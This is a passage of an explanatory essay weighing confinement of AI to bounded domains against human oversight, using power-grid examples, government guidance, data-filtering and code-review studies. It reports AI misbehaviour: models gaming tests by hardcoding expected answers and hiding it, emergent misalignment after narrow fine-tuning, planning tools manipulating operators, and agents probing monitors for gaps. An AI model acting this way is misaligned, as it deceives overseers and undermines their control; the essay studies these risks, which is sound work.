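The engineers could probably have saved more energy, but they kept the AI within a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed and planned to widen it as the technology matured. Even within this range, the AI found new solutions that surprised the operators. For example, it used winter weather to produce colder water than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling.

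This is good evidence that a learned controller can be useful inside tight limits. But Google owned the whole system and could fall back on conventional cooling, which would use some extra electricity. A grid company shares its network with other companies and millions of customers, and may have no neutral state to return to.

### What operators use in 2025 and 2026

Grid and plant operators mostly use AI in less ambitious ways. On 3 December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies published guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* finds that operators typically use predictive machine learning close to the equipment and large language models in the business offices.

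Some local controllers run small, pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or help maintain a safe state. Other models identify early signs of equipment trouble, predict when a machine will need maintenance, or recommend actions to operators. Language models and agents may help improve business processes in the offices, sometimes using data exported from the plant. CISA's list includes both established and potential uses, without estimates of how common each is.

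Most of these systems are narrow, and many only give advice, but general-purpose models are moving closer to grid operations. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) describes a first step towards agents that help the companies running high-voltage networks study their grids. An engineer describes a study in words, and the agent runs the simulations and summarises the results. Mistakes in a simulation don't affect the real grid, but engineers may act on the agent's summary, so the design requires human oversight.

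Researchers have also tested learned systems that act directly:

- *AI-Driven Stabilization in Power Grids through Controlling Line Admittances* (2026) trained a controller to adjust how easily current flows through transmission lines after a fault. It reduced frequency fluctuations by 53 percent on average, but only in a simplified model of the UK grid.
- *GridPilot* (2026) tested a way for AI data centres to cut their electricity use when the grid needs help. It combines predictive software with a simple, fixed emergency path that bypasses that software. The typical response took 97 milliseconds and the slowest of 90 trials took 101, well within the 700 milliseconds allowed for a fast reserve service in the Nordic countries. The prototype had only three graphics processors, while a real data centre has many thousands.

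GridPilot shows that engineers can leave the fastest response to a fixed rule and use AI to plan ahead.

A lack of guarantees is one reason more of this work has not reached real grids. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* project aims to coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries in Great Britain, which together could provide as much flexibility as several large power plants. Its researchers consider multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many AI controllers learn by trial and error, a promising method, but say its lack of safety guarantees prevents grid operators from adopting it.

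### How Safeguarded AI changed course

The Oxford project is part of Safeguarded AI, the £59 million programme that Ammann directs at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In early 2024, the programme set out to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. A "gatekeeper" would let the AI's output through only if it came with evidence of meeting the safety specification. ARIA hoped that successful demonstrations would build a consensus for deploying powerful AI only in this way.

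ARIA has since abandoned much of that plan and stopped choosing a team to develop specialised machine learning for the gatekeeper. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, so he thought many of the necessary capabilities would soon arrive anyway. The programme moved the £18 million set aside for the machine learning work into tools for mathematical modelling and proof.

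ARIA also cancelled the second phase of its work on physical systems such as energy networks, although existing projects could finish. An earlier version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page says that AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that companies might withhold high-risk, dual-use AI from open release. Proving that a gatekeeper works would do less to limit such AI if people could already use it without one. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

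The programme now focuses on cybersecurity. According to ARIA's current *Safeguarded AI* page, teams can apply for funding to build critical software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties. They will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will try to break what they build. ARIA has not yet announced the winners of an earlier funding round for this work. Ammann still hopes to extend the methods to energy and transport as they mature, but the programme is due to end in late 2027.

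Its energy work has so far produced only research results. The Oxford team has developed a method for coordinating many devices within a network's limits, and has shown that AI data centres could help stabilise a grid's frequency. Neither ARIA nor the Oxford team reports a verified AI controller running a real grid.

The change of course suggests that confinement takes a long time to establish. The programme needed years to build its tools, and general-purpose AI spread widely before they were ready. The change does not show that guaranteed safe AI is impossible, because a failed proof was not the reason ARIA cancelled the energy work.

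### What governments advise

The guidance from CISA and its partners is voluntary but fairly strict. It advises operators to first ask whether an established technology would do the job. If they choose AI, they should test it away from live equipment, set performance thresholds below which the plant returns to conventional control, and make sure they can bypass or replace the AI if it fails.

CISA is especially cautious about language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology, partly because they can invent plausible but false information. The grid company could therefore use one to draft a maintenance report, but should not let it decide whether a line is safe to switch back on.

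The agencies also recommend limiting AI's active control of infrastructure unless a human is in the loop. The balancing controller acts too fast for that, but CISA suggests using safety thresholds, separate sensors or changes in the system's state to trigger human intervention. An operator could let the controller make routine adjustments but require approval before it enters an unusual operating mode. Engineers would also approve any change to the limits.

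Operators also need to keep their own skills. CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may forget how to run equipment manually, or may miss a danger because the AI missed it. It recommends training them to check the AI against other evidence, such as voltage readings, vibration or what they can see and hear.

Attackers are another reason for the advice. Dalrymple notes that power grids and water systems once used dedicated wires for connections that now run over the internet, and general-purpose AI lets more people carry out sophisticated attacks. CISA therefore prefers designs that send data out of the plant's network to the AI without giving the AI permanent access back in. This confinement protects the plant even if someone takes over the AI, but it only works for systems that give advice, because an AI that controls equipment has to send commands back.

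The safety check still helps if an attacker takes over the controller, because the attacker's commands have to pass it too, but not if the attacker can change the limits or falsify the measurements it relies on. Mathematical proof can make such tampering harder. Ammann points to HACMS, an American military research programme in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter. But the effort such proofs require has grown quickly with the size of the software, so her programme aims to have AI do more of the work.

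### How a local fault becomes a blackout

A power grid can be in danger even when every part of it is within its limits. Suppose three identical lines supply a city, and each can carry 100 MW. The city needs 210 MW, so each line carries 70 MW. If one line fails, the other two have to carry 105 MW each, which overloads them. If their protective switches then disconnect them, the whole city loses power in what engineers call a cascading failure.

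To survive the loss of any one line, the company has to keep the total at or below what the remaining two can carry, which is 200 MW. In general, with $n$ identical lines that share the load equally and can each carry $C$, the safe total is

$$(n - 1) \times C$$

A safety specification for the controller therefore has to cover the whole network after a fault, as well as each line beforehand. Engineers know how to write such a rule, which is one of the best arguments for infrastructure as a bounded domain. However, the rule leaves a third of the lines' combined capacity unused in normal conditions and covers only one failure at a time. If an attacker or a storm disables two lines, the last one can carry at most half of the original load.

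AI could make simultaneous failures more likely if many companies use the same controller. Suppose 40 batteries in different regions have identical controllers, and each is allowed to change its output by up to 50 MW. If all 40 react to the same misleading signal, they could change their combined output by 2,000 MW, even though each passes its own check. CISA also warns that AI can increase the risk of cascading failure by coupling actions more tightly.

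The same problem could arise among millions of individually harmless home devices. Mateusz's specification for a Bounded AI includes a question about effects outside the domain for this reason, but no battery owner can answer it for all the others. The operator of the wider grid would have to set and enforce a limit on how much the devices can change in total.

### The cost of switching off

The grid company can in principle always return to conventional control, but doing so may become disruptive if the company comes to rely on what the AI makes possible. Suppose the AI manages the lines precisely enough for the region to receive 1,000 MW at peak times, while conventional control can safely deliver only 940 MW. Operators could switch the AI off on a quiet night without anyone noticing, but switching it off on the coldest evening of the year would leave customers 60 MW short.

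Now suppose the operators suspect a fault in the AI that could cause a blackout. If they want to minimise the expected cost, they should switch the AI off when

$$q \times B > S$$

where $q$ is the probability that leaving it on causes a blackout, $B$ is the cost of the blackout and $S$ is the cost of switching off. If a blackout would cost £200 million and switching off costs £2 million, they should act once the probability exceeds 1 percent. If switching off costs £20 million, they should wait until it exceeds 10 percent. The AI has not become any safer, but it is now reasonable for the operators to tolerate ten times as much risk.

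Google's cooling AI was easier to switch off because it saved energy but the data centres did not need it to stay cool. The grid company could aim for the same position by keeping enough spare capacity to meet peak demand without the AI. It could also run the grid conventionally for a few days each year to test the fallback and give operators practice. Both measures use up some of the savings that justified the AI, so managers may be tempted to drop them after several years without a serious fault. By then, the operators may have little recent experience of running the grid without the AI.

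## Whether confinement holds

If confined systems are to replace general-purpose AI, they have to work in medicine, software and other fields where it is much harder than on a power grid to list what a system might do. That would require five things to be true:

- Developers can give a system a useful skill without giving it dangerous general skill.
- Training on a narrow task changes only how the system does that task.
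- The domain itself contains nothing catastrophic.
- Narrow systems do not add up to a general agent when they work together.
- The system has no reason to exceed its limits.

Few boundaries need all five assumptions. For instance, if a controller can only choose from a few harmless actions, it hardly matters what else it knows. Evidence against one assumption can therefore rule out one kind of confinement but not another.

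### Leaving knowledge out of a model

A language model learns about a subject from text, so the simplest way to keep it ignorant of that subject is to remove the text before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with biology that might help someone make a biological weapon. They used a keyword search to flag documents containing at least two suspicious terms and, in the strictest version, deleted every flagged document, about 8 percent of the main training text. They then trained models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), and tested them with questions about related but harmless knowledge.

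When the filtered models had to judge each possible answer separately, they did no better than chance. On other subjects, they did about as well as an unfiltered model.

Anyone who downloads a model can train it further, so it matters how much training it takes to restore the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the kind of text that had been filtered out, and the models still showed substantial resistance to learning it. Methods that suppress knowledge after training usually fail within a few hundred steps, probably because they mostly hide the knowledge instead of erasing it. One of the best stopped working after further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles, so a company could accidentally undo such a safeguard while adapting a model to its own documents.

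Filtering is not permanent either. The retraining took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that an attacker who could do that much could probably do more. They expect good training text to be harder to obtain than computing power.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases from training data instead of whole documents. They had reason to think that models learn from very short pieces of text, since the early language model GPT-2 picked up basic French from phrases quoted in English documents. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, filtering out medical content as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge while trying to keep biology.

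The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With whole-document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The filtered model did little better than guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. Filtering also became more effective as models grew, which is encouraging because frontier models are far larger than these. The filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one did, although some researchers had worried that a model ignorant of a subject would not recognise which questions to refuse.

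Developers can probably keep specific knowledge out of a model, then, but confinement requires removing much more. Both experiments removed only one subject, whereas a Bounded AI for chemistry would have to lose most subjects other than chemistry. A filter can find facts about a particular virus because they appear in a small share of documents, but people persuade, plan and deceive in almost every kind of writing. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for tendencies such as producing toxic text. Persuasion and planning may be just as hard to filter out, and neither experiment tested them.

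A filtered model can also use facts in its prompt that it never learned in training. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, their filtered models answered well. Web access would therefore undo much of the protection, and developers would have to limit the model's actions as well as its knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues think this could help companies that keep their models on their own servers. Such a company could train one model with little dangerous knowledge and connect it to a specialist database only for trusted users. The public version would then have much less of that knowledge for anyone to extract than Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, which share a single model that has it.

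### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Training a large model from scratch is expensive. A company that wants a medical or legal system may instead fine-tune a general-purpose model, which means training it a little further on examples from the domain.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of code with security holes. When asked questions unrelated to code, the model then expressed a willingness to kill people and a desire to take over the world, though neither was in the training examples (Schreiber and Goldstein, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, 2026). Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it did not appear when the code was secure or when the examples presented insecure code as educational, so insecure code alone does not explain it.

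The misalignment rate depends heavily on the questions. It was 20 percent on eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked afterwards because the answers were interesting, and 6 percent on 48 questions they had chosen in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 models with public parameters. They had the models complete 240 neutral sentences, one of which began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 completed this with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but wrote about threatening the person with a gun after training on insecure code.

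GPT-4o showed the effect again, but only two of the 12 public models did so consistently. Both had more than 200 billion parameters. If larger models are more susceptible, that is a problem for confinement, because companies will often want to start from the most capable model available.

The public models learned most of the task before their behaviour elsewhere got worse. In five of the seven training runs that produced the effect, stopping early would have prevented it and kept at least 90 percent of the new skill. Outsiders cannot stop GPT-4o's training partway, but making smaller changes at each step removed about three-quarters of the misalignment. To use these remedies, a developer has to test how the model behaves outside its domain, which a company that thinks of its product as narrow may not do.

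Training data can have this effect without containing anything harmful. Schreiber and Goldstein cite research in which models became misaligned after training on reward hacking (satisfying a test without doing the job). Suppose the grid company fine-tunes a general-purpose model on ten years of maintenance plans, some of which met the paperwork requirements but skipped an inspection. The model might learn to skip inspections, or it might learn to deceive people more generally.

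Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes three competing explanations:

- Fine-tuning strengthens a misaligned persona already present in the model.
- The model responds to the intent or context that the examples imply.
- The effect comes from the training process itself.

The persona explanation has some experimental support. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified a pattern inside models that corresponds to a "toxic persona", and found that strengthening it made the models behave worse and weakening it made them behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, made otherwise well-behaved models misaligned in up to 62 percent of cases by strengthening single patterns. They also searched for web documents associated with these patterns and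 found recurring stories about villains and domination.

If this explanation is right, the problem comes from the general text a model learned from before fine-tuning. AlphaFold 2 learned from protein data instead, so bad training data would probably only make it predict protein structures incorrectly. The risk is greater for domain-specific products built on general-purpose models.

The effect may also be less stable than these results suggest. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that it depended on apparently minor features of the training data. Misaligned models seemed to recover after a few good examples, but much of this apparent recovery came from differences in the length of the answers. Once the researchers removed those differences, they could repeatedly push the models into misalignment and back. A company should therefore be careful about treating a quick recovery as a cure.

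### When the domain itself is dangerous

In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues showed that people could use a narrow drug-discovery model to find toxic compounds. Drug developers predict toxicity to avoid it, but the same knowledge can help someone who wants toxic compounds. The resulting list could still be dangerous even though the model stayed within its domain and needed no information about politics, persuasion or hacking. The demonstration took place only on a computer and did not produce a weapon.

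Filtering out toxicity data would not help much here, because a model trained without it would be worse at finding safe drugs. The clinical trials in Mateusz's lab-assistant example would not help either, because they protect patients from accidental harm, and someone who wanted to make a poison would skip them. In such a domain, safety depends on who can use the system and what happens to its output.

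Mateusz warns that in high-risk domains like this one, the benefits may make people too optimistic about safety. Developers may then prepare for common, short-term problems and neglect rare ones that could do far more damage.

A system can also do harm by succeeding at the task its developers chose. Drexler mentions XiaoIce, a chatbot whose training objectives included forming supportive emotional relationships and keeping conversations going as long as possible. Even if its developers confined it perfectly to conversation, it could harm users who came to spend too much of their lives talking to it. Suleyman's proposed AI companion would have the same problem, so it would need limits on its objectives as well as its domain.

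### Whether narrow systems add up to a general one

A large enough collection of narrow services could do everything a general agent does, but Drexler argues that it need not behave like one. Services can compete for the same job or criticise each other's plans, and a person can consult one without going through the rest. A service that always gives the same output for the same input cannot negotiate with other services or adapt to their aims, so it cannot collude with them.

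Drexler also expected specialisation to come naturally, because off-task abilities cost money. A racing car, for example, cannot carry a busload of passengers. He saw no compelling advantage in training one undifferentiated system for tasks as different as conversation and driving.

Since 2019, AI development has mostly moved away from collections of services. Companies found that they could adapt one large model, trained on general text, to a huge range of tasks, and they now build their leading products this way. A collection of services might still be safer, but developers would have to choose that design deliberately.

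In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre proposes composite systems in which no component comes close to AGI. The components could communicate more efficiently in ways people cannot understand, but Aguirre would give human understanding priority. Composite systems might take more engineering effort than one giant network, so he sees limits on computing power as a way to make them the more practical option.

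*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) raises the main objection, which is that AGI may first emerge as a patchwork of this kind, without anyone deciding to build it. Agents that each fall short of AGI could combine complementary skills, as people do in a company. They could also interact through a market, where prices bring together information that no single participant has in full.

Suppose the grid company connects four services, for repair planning, demand forecasting, purchasing and customer messages. The planner finds that repairs would be cheaper this Sunday if demand were lower. The forecasting service estimates how far demand would have to fall, the messaging service persuades customers to use less power, and the purchasing service orders the parts. Each service has done only its own job, but together they have changed how a whole city uses power to suit a maintenance schedule, without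 anyone approving it.

Testing each service separately would not reveal this. With $n$ services, the number of pairs that could interact is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

Four services form 6 pairs and forty form 780, not counting groups of three or more. The company could leave engineers fewer combinations to consider by allowing only certain connections. If the planner had been able to receive forecasts but not send requests to the messaging service, the Sunday plan would have been impossible.

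Confinement also depends on what coordinates the services. Engineers can inspect an ordinary program that passes fixed types of data between the services. If a general-purpose model coordinates them instead, one component is already general, and the design may no longer meet Aguirre's condition.

Drexler expects some services to routinely interact in harmful ways, but thinks researchers would become familiar with these failures as the technology developed, instead of suddenly facing a single, very powerful agent. This depends on the early failures being small enough to learn from.

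### Whether tools turn into agents

Karnofsky's tool AI displays a plan and leaves a person to act on it. In a 2012 reply, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that making such a tool safe would take much the same expertise as making an agent safe. Both have to model the world, search for plans and work out what the user wants.

Yudkowsky also argued that displaying the plan is harder than it sounds. A chess program's full reason for a move may be a tree of billions of positions, which nobody can check. A planning tool therefore has to select what to show its user, and its developers have to define what makes a selection good.

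Suppose the grid company scores its planning tool on how well operators can predict a plan's results after reading the tool's report. The tool could score highly by recommending a planned blackout, because its results are easy to predict. If the company scores the tool on the results themselves, the highest-scoring report might be a false one that persuades operators to approve a good plan. In both cases, the tool only displays information, but its score depends on how that information influences people.

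Drexler disagrees that good advice has to involve manipulation. Developers can optimise a system to suggest actions that would have good results if taken, without optimising it to get people to take them. The system could present several options with their costs, benefits and risks. Even so, Drexler thinks competition may favour systems with misleadingly appealing messages.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools and quicker to act. An agent can always choose to only answer questions, as a tool does, so the ability to act should never make it worse, provided it has enough data to learn when acting helps. Agents can also choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a question and which experiment to run next. These choices can save a lot of effort. For example, researchers who check the results of a medical trial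 as they arrive can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a trial of fixed size would need.

Many of the actions Branwen describes take place inside the computer. Choosing which part of a photograph to examine, for example, does not give a program power over the world. Choosing experiments does affect the world, but a system can do this within one laboratory. The argument is therefore a good reason to expect pressure for more autonomy, but a weaker reason to expect a narrow system to leave its field.

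*Tools want to become agents* suggests that a general planning tool might propose that a person let it act as an agent. The best plan uses all of the person's resources effectively, and the tool itself may be one of the most powerful. But the person would still have to accept the plan, and the argument does not apply to a system that cannot make plans involving itself, such as AlphaFold 2.

Some general-purpose models have already shown unwanted initiative. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), describes how Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on programming tasks by writing in the answers the tests expected. Users reported that it sometimes hid the cheating. Neither they nor Anthropic wanted this. The page argues that training AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven and agent-like. This is evidence against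 relying on instructions to keep a general-purpose model acting as a tool, but it is weaker evidence about systems that never learned to plan.

Even supporters of tool AI accept part of the argument. Aguirre writes that it may be hard to create an extremely general and capable system that nobody could easily make autonomous. Developers might limit its ability to plan, or build it to avoid questions about what actions to take.

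Max Tegmark replied to such objections in 2024 that his definition of tool AI already requires it to be controllable. A system without a quantitative guarantee of control would fail the safety standards, and its developer could not release it. The developer would have to demonstrate safety, as aircraft and drug makers do. Governments could restrict who may use tools that are controllable but very harmful, as they do with plastic explosives.

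One reader replied that this definition would count an independent agent as a tool if people could control it, which makes "tool AI" little more than another name for safe AI. The definition gives regulators a clear principle, but it does not show that developers could build a useful system that meets it. Engineers can prove a limit on a battery's output, but they have no comparable proof that people can control a large general-purpose model.

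Mateusz argues instead that because Bounded AI allows agents within narrow domains, it provides some of the benefits that would tempt people to break a ban on agents or exploit a vague definition of "tool". Mateusz thinks this largely eases the problems with tool AI, but does not claim that it removes them.

According to Mateusz, safeguards added after training work only if the system lacks the abilities to get around them. Unlike a protein model, a software agent that understands its monitor can look for gaps in it and may find one. Limits on actions therefore work best together with limits on ability, which are the harder of the two to achieve in a general-purpose model.

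### What each boundary depends on

The assumptions matter to different degrees for different boundaries:

| Boundary | What has to be true | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Developers can separate useful skill from dangerous skill | The job needs the dangerous knowledge, or a user supplies it |
| Actions | Nothing the system may do is catastrophic, alone or in combination | A permitted action does serious damage, or the system gets around the limit |
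| Time and resources | Short tasks do not add up to a long plan | One service passes instructions to the next |
| Goals | A tool that can plan does not try to influence its users | People follow its advice without checking it |
| Users | The model does what approved users intend | The model misbehaves without anyone asking it to |

Limits on actions hold up best when the permitted actions are few and a simple program enforces them. Engineers then do not need to know whether the model has hidden abilities or whether fine-tuning has changed its character. The safety check on the grid company's batteries is one such limit.

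This protection is much weaker for systems that write software or give advice. Such a system may be permitted only to produce text, but the text could contain almost any program or plan. Limiting the system's knowledge can help, especially if the job doesn't require dangerous facts. A general-purpose model that a company has fine-tuned for one profession and told to stay on topic has neither kind of protection. It keeps most of its general skill, may misbehave in ways nobody tested for, and stays within its domain only as long as it follows the instruction.

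## The benefits each strategy gives up

Limiting an AI system usually means giving up some of the good it could do. A confined system can't help outside its domain, so the loss depends on what general-purpose AI can do that narrow systems can't. A supervised system often has to wait for people, and how much is lost depends on how much their review slows work down and whether organisations accept the delay or skip the review.

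### What narrow systems would miss

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre argues that "we may lose surprisingly little" by forgoing AGI and superintelligence. He writes that people have only begun to use the AI they already have, and that some of the most capable systems, such as those that recognise speech or make scientific predictions, are narrow. He sees no need for an artificial nuclear physicist when human physicists could have better tools. He concedes that cures for diseases would take longer to arrive.

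Aguirre would allow general systems that are about as capable as people, and smarter ones that only answer questions. Strict confinement, which would limit every system to one domain, would exclude both, so it would give up more benefits than he estimates.

Some of that loss would come from tasks too small to justify a system of their own. Suppose the grid company has 200 tasks that AI could do. Ten are worth £2 million a year each and the other 190 are worth £50,000 each, for a total of £29.5 million. If a narrow system costs £500,000 a year to build, test and maintain, the company will only build systems for the ten larger tasks. It gains £20 million and spends £5 million, leaving £15 million, or about half of the total. A general-purpose agent could attempt all 200 tasks.

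The loss shrinks if narrow systems get cheaper. At £40,000 each, the company would build all 200 and keep £21.5 million, or 73 percent. Costs could fall if AI services developed further services, as Drexler proposes. But somebody would still have to define each task, so a narrow system can't help with a problem that nobody has thought to give it.

### General and specialised systems in 2026

Mathematics provides the best evidence against relying on narrow AI. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, the company's general-purpose model. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) describes the result as a proof of the generalised hypothesis, a broader statement, in 17.4 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a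 mathematical argument. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several checking programs the next day.

Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Their result was stronger than one OpenAI had released in September. Both companies mainly build general-purpose models. They may have given these models extra training in mathematics, but neither makes specialised theorem provers.

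In 2024, specialised systems were still ahead in mathematics. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, both built for the subject, reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In 2025, general-purpose language models from Google and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard. General models overtook the narrow ones even though mathematics should be one of the easiest fields for a narrow system, because it has definite right answers and no physical side effects.

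These results don't show that a mathematician's assistant has to be general, because nobody has trained an equally large model on mathematics alone and compared it with a general one. The same limit applies to MAI-DxO, which relies on general models. In both cases, the evidence shows where the ability came from but not whether developers could have obtained it another way.

The Riemann proof also fits Aguirre's picture fairly well, since an expert used a powerful tool to solve a problem in their own field. It is a stronger argument against replacing general models with narrow ones than against tool AI.

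A company could confine a general model to mathematics by letting it output only Lean code, which a simple program would accept or reject. Mathematicians would keep most of the benefit. They would still have to read the statement the model had proved, but they would not have to trust the model or follow its reasoning.

Without a checker like Lean, requiring human review would have meant giving up the result. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a human-readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". At ten minutes a page, one person would need about 21 years of full-time work to read it. Few other fields have anything like Lean, so a comparable discovery in medicine or economics might go unused while people tried to understand it.

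Specialised systems probably still lead in fields where the input is measurements rather than language. In February 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running an AI model for its daily forecasts. The model learned from decades of weather records and takes in readings such as temperature and wind at hundreds of thousands of points around the world. A chatbot has no good way to process such input. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, similarly learned from a large collection of known structures.

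Confining AI to bounded domains would therefore lose little in weather forecasting or protein structure prediction. But a general-purpose agent can run the weather model or AlphaFold as a tool, so people who allow general-purpose AI can have the benefits of both kinds of system. Aguirre's "surprisingly little" is plausible for fields with plentiful data and clear right answers, but much harder to defend for open-ended research or for the grid company's 190 small tasks.

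### What happened to review when programmers used AI

Software development shows the drawbacks of human review, because programmers use AI heavily and their tools record every change. A programmer usually submits a change as a "pull request", which a colleague is supposed to review before it is added to the main program.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a business software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company reached it in ten months. Pull requests per active developer rose from about 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. AI accounts for between a 1.5-fold increase and the whole doubling. The range is this wide because the rest of the increase came in early 2026 for all developers at once, and the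 data can't show how much of it was due to AI.

The number of reviewers did not keep up:

| | Before the rise | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests in total (early 2025 = 100) | 100 | 310 |
| Developers who review (early 2025 = 100) | 100 | 150 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

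These figures imply that pull requests without any human review rose about ninefold, from 11 to 99 for every 100 the company used to produce. Many of the remaining reviews were approvals without a comment.

Yet the share of changes that developers later reverted, or undid, did not rise. Programmers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Much of the old human review may have added little, or the AI reviewers may have caught the same mistakes. The damage may also not have shown up yet, since He and colleagues point out that these measures miss undetected defects, incidents and code that will be hard to maintain. Reverts are a particularly poor guide to sabotage, because developers can't revert a hidden security hole until they find it.

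Review did slow some work down. AI-written pull requests took about 20 percent longer to get from the first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same programmer in the same month. But the company mostly avoided the delay by letting work bypass the reviewers. The number of reviewers had grown by half, so if each had kept the old workload, they could have handled about 150 pull requests for every 100 before, instead of 310, and the company would have kept less than a quarter of the increase. The study therefore shows a conflict between output and human review, which the company resolved in favour of output.

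AI developers may be doing the same. *Comprehension Audits* looked at public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the pull request's author reviewed about 80 percent of those that showed no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappears after weighting by contributor, so it may have more to do with which people use AI than with how they treat its code. But the review rate fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", who apparently run many coding agents at once.

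### Why much more code led to few more releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared people who had started using AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. The effect got smaller at each step from writing code to publishing a finished version:

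| Stage | Output after adopting AI tools, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180 percent, but releases rose by only 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. They estimate that output and effort are poor substitutes for each other, so extra code helps little unless people also do more work on it in later stages.

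The model makes it possible to work out how much programmers could gain from unlimited free code. If people's effort at later stages stayed the same, and AI did not help them there, output $n$ stages later could grow to at most

$$\left(1 - 0.75^{\,n}\right)^{-1/3}$$

times its old level. That is a rise of 59 percent at the next stage but only 9 percent after five stages, when the software is released. To get much more than this, AI has to take over some of the later work, and part of that work is the review on which oversight depends.

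However, Demirer and colleagues inferred the human bottleneck from the pattern of results. The later stages also include design, coordination and deciding when a product is ready, so review is only one possible constraint on releases. The headline comparison also overstates the gap somewhat, because the 180 percent includes work by autonomous agents. These agents could not publish releases themselves, so the study counts their effect on releases as zero.

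A shortage of users may matter too. The number of new apps rose in most of the four app marketplaces the study examined, but total use of new apps did not. Dropping human review would not help a company whose customers don't want more software.

Neither study shows what share of AI's benefits people would lose by insisting on proper oversight. Demirer and colleagues counted releases and He and colleagues counted pull requests, and neither count measures how much good the software did. The studies do suggest that the loss could be large where AI produces work quickly and people have to read it, and small where something else was limiting progress anyway.

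### A break-even formula

The lost benefits only matter in comparison with the harm that each strategy prevents. Let $V$ be the full benefit of advanced AI, $b$ the share that a strategy obtains, $p$ the chance that the strategy ends in catastrophe and $L$ the cost of that catastrophe. If a catastrophe wipes out the benefit, the strategy is worth

$$(1-p)\,bV - pL$$

Suppose that oversight obtains 90 percent of AI's potential benefit, $V$, with a 5 percent chance of a catastrophe that causes a loss of $L$, and confinement obtains 50 percent with a 1 percent chance. If a catastrophe eliminates the benefit, the expected value of oversight is $0.855V - 0.05L$ and that of confinement is $0.495V - 0.01L$. Confinement gives up $0.36V$ to avoid an expected loss of $0.04L$, so it has the higher expected value only if $L$ is more than nine times $V$.

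These are assumed values, so it is worth changing them one at a time:

| Change to the starting values | Confinement wins if $L$ is more than |
|---|---|
| No change | 9.0$V$ |
| Confinement obtains 80% of the benefit | 1.6$V$ |
| Oversight obtains only 60% of the benefit | 1.9$V$ |
| Oversight has a 20% chance of catastrophe | 1.2$V$ |
| Oversight has a 2% chance of catastrophe | 38.7$V$ |
| Confinement has a 4% chance of catastrophe | 37.5$V$ |

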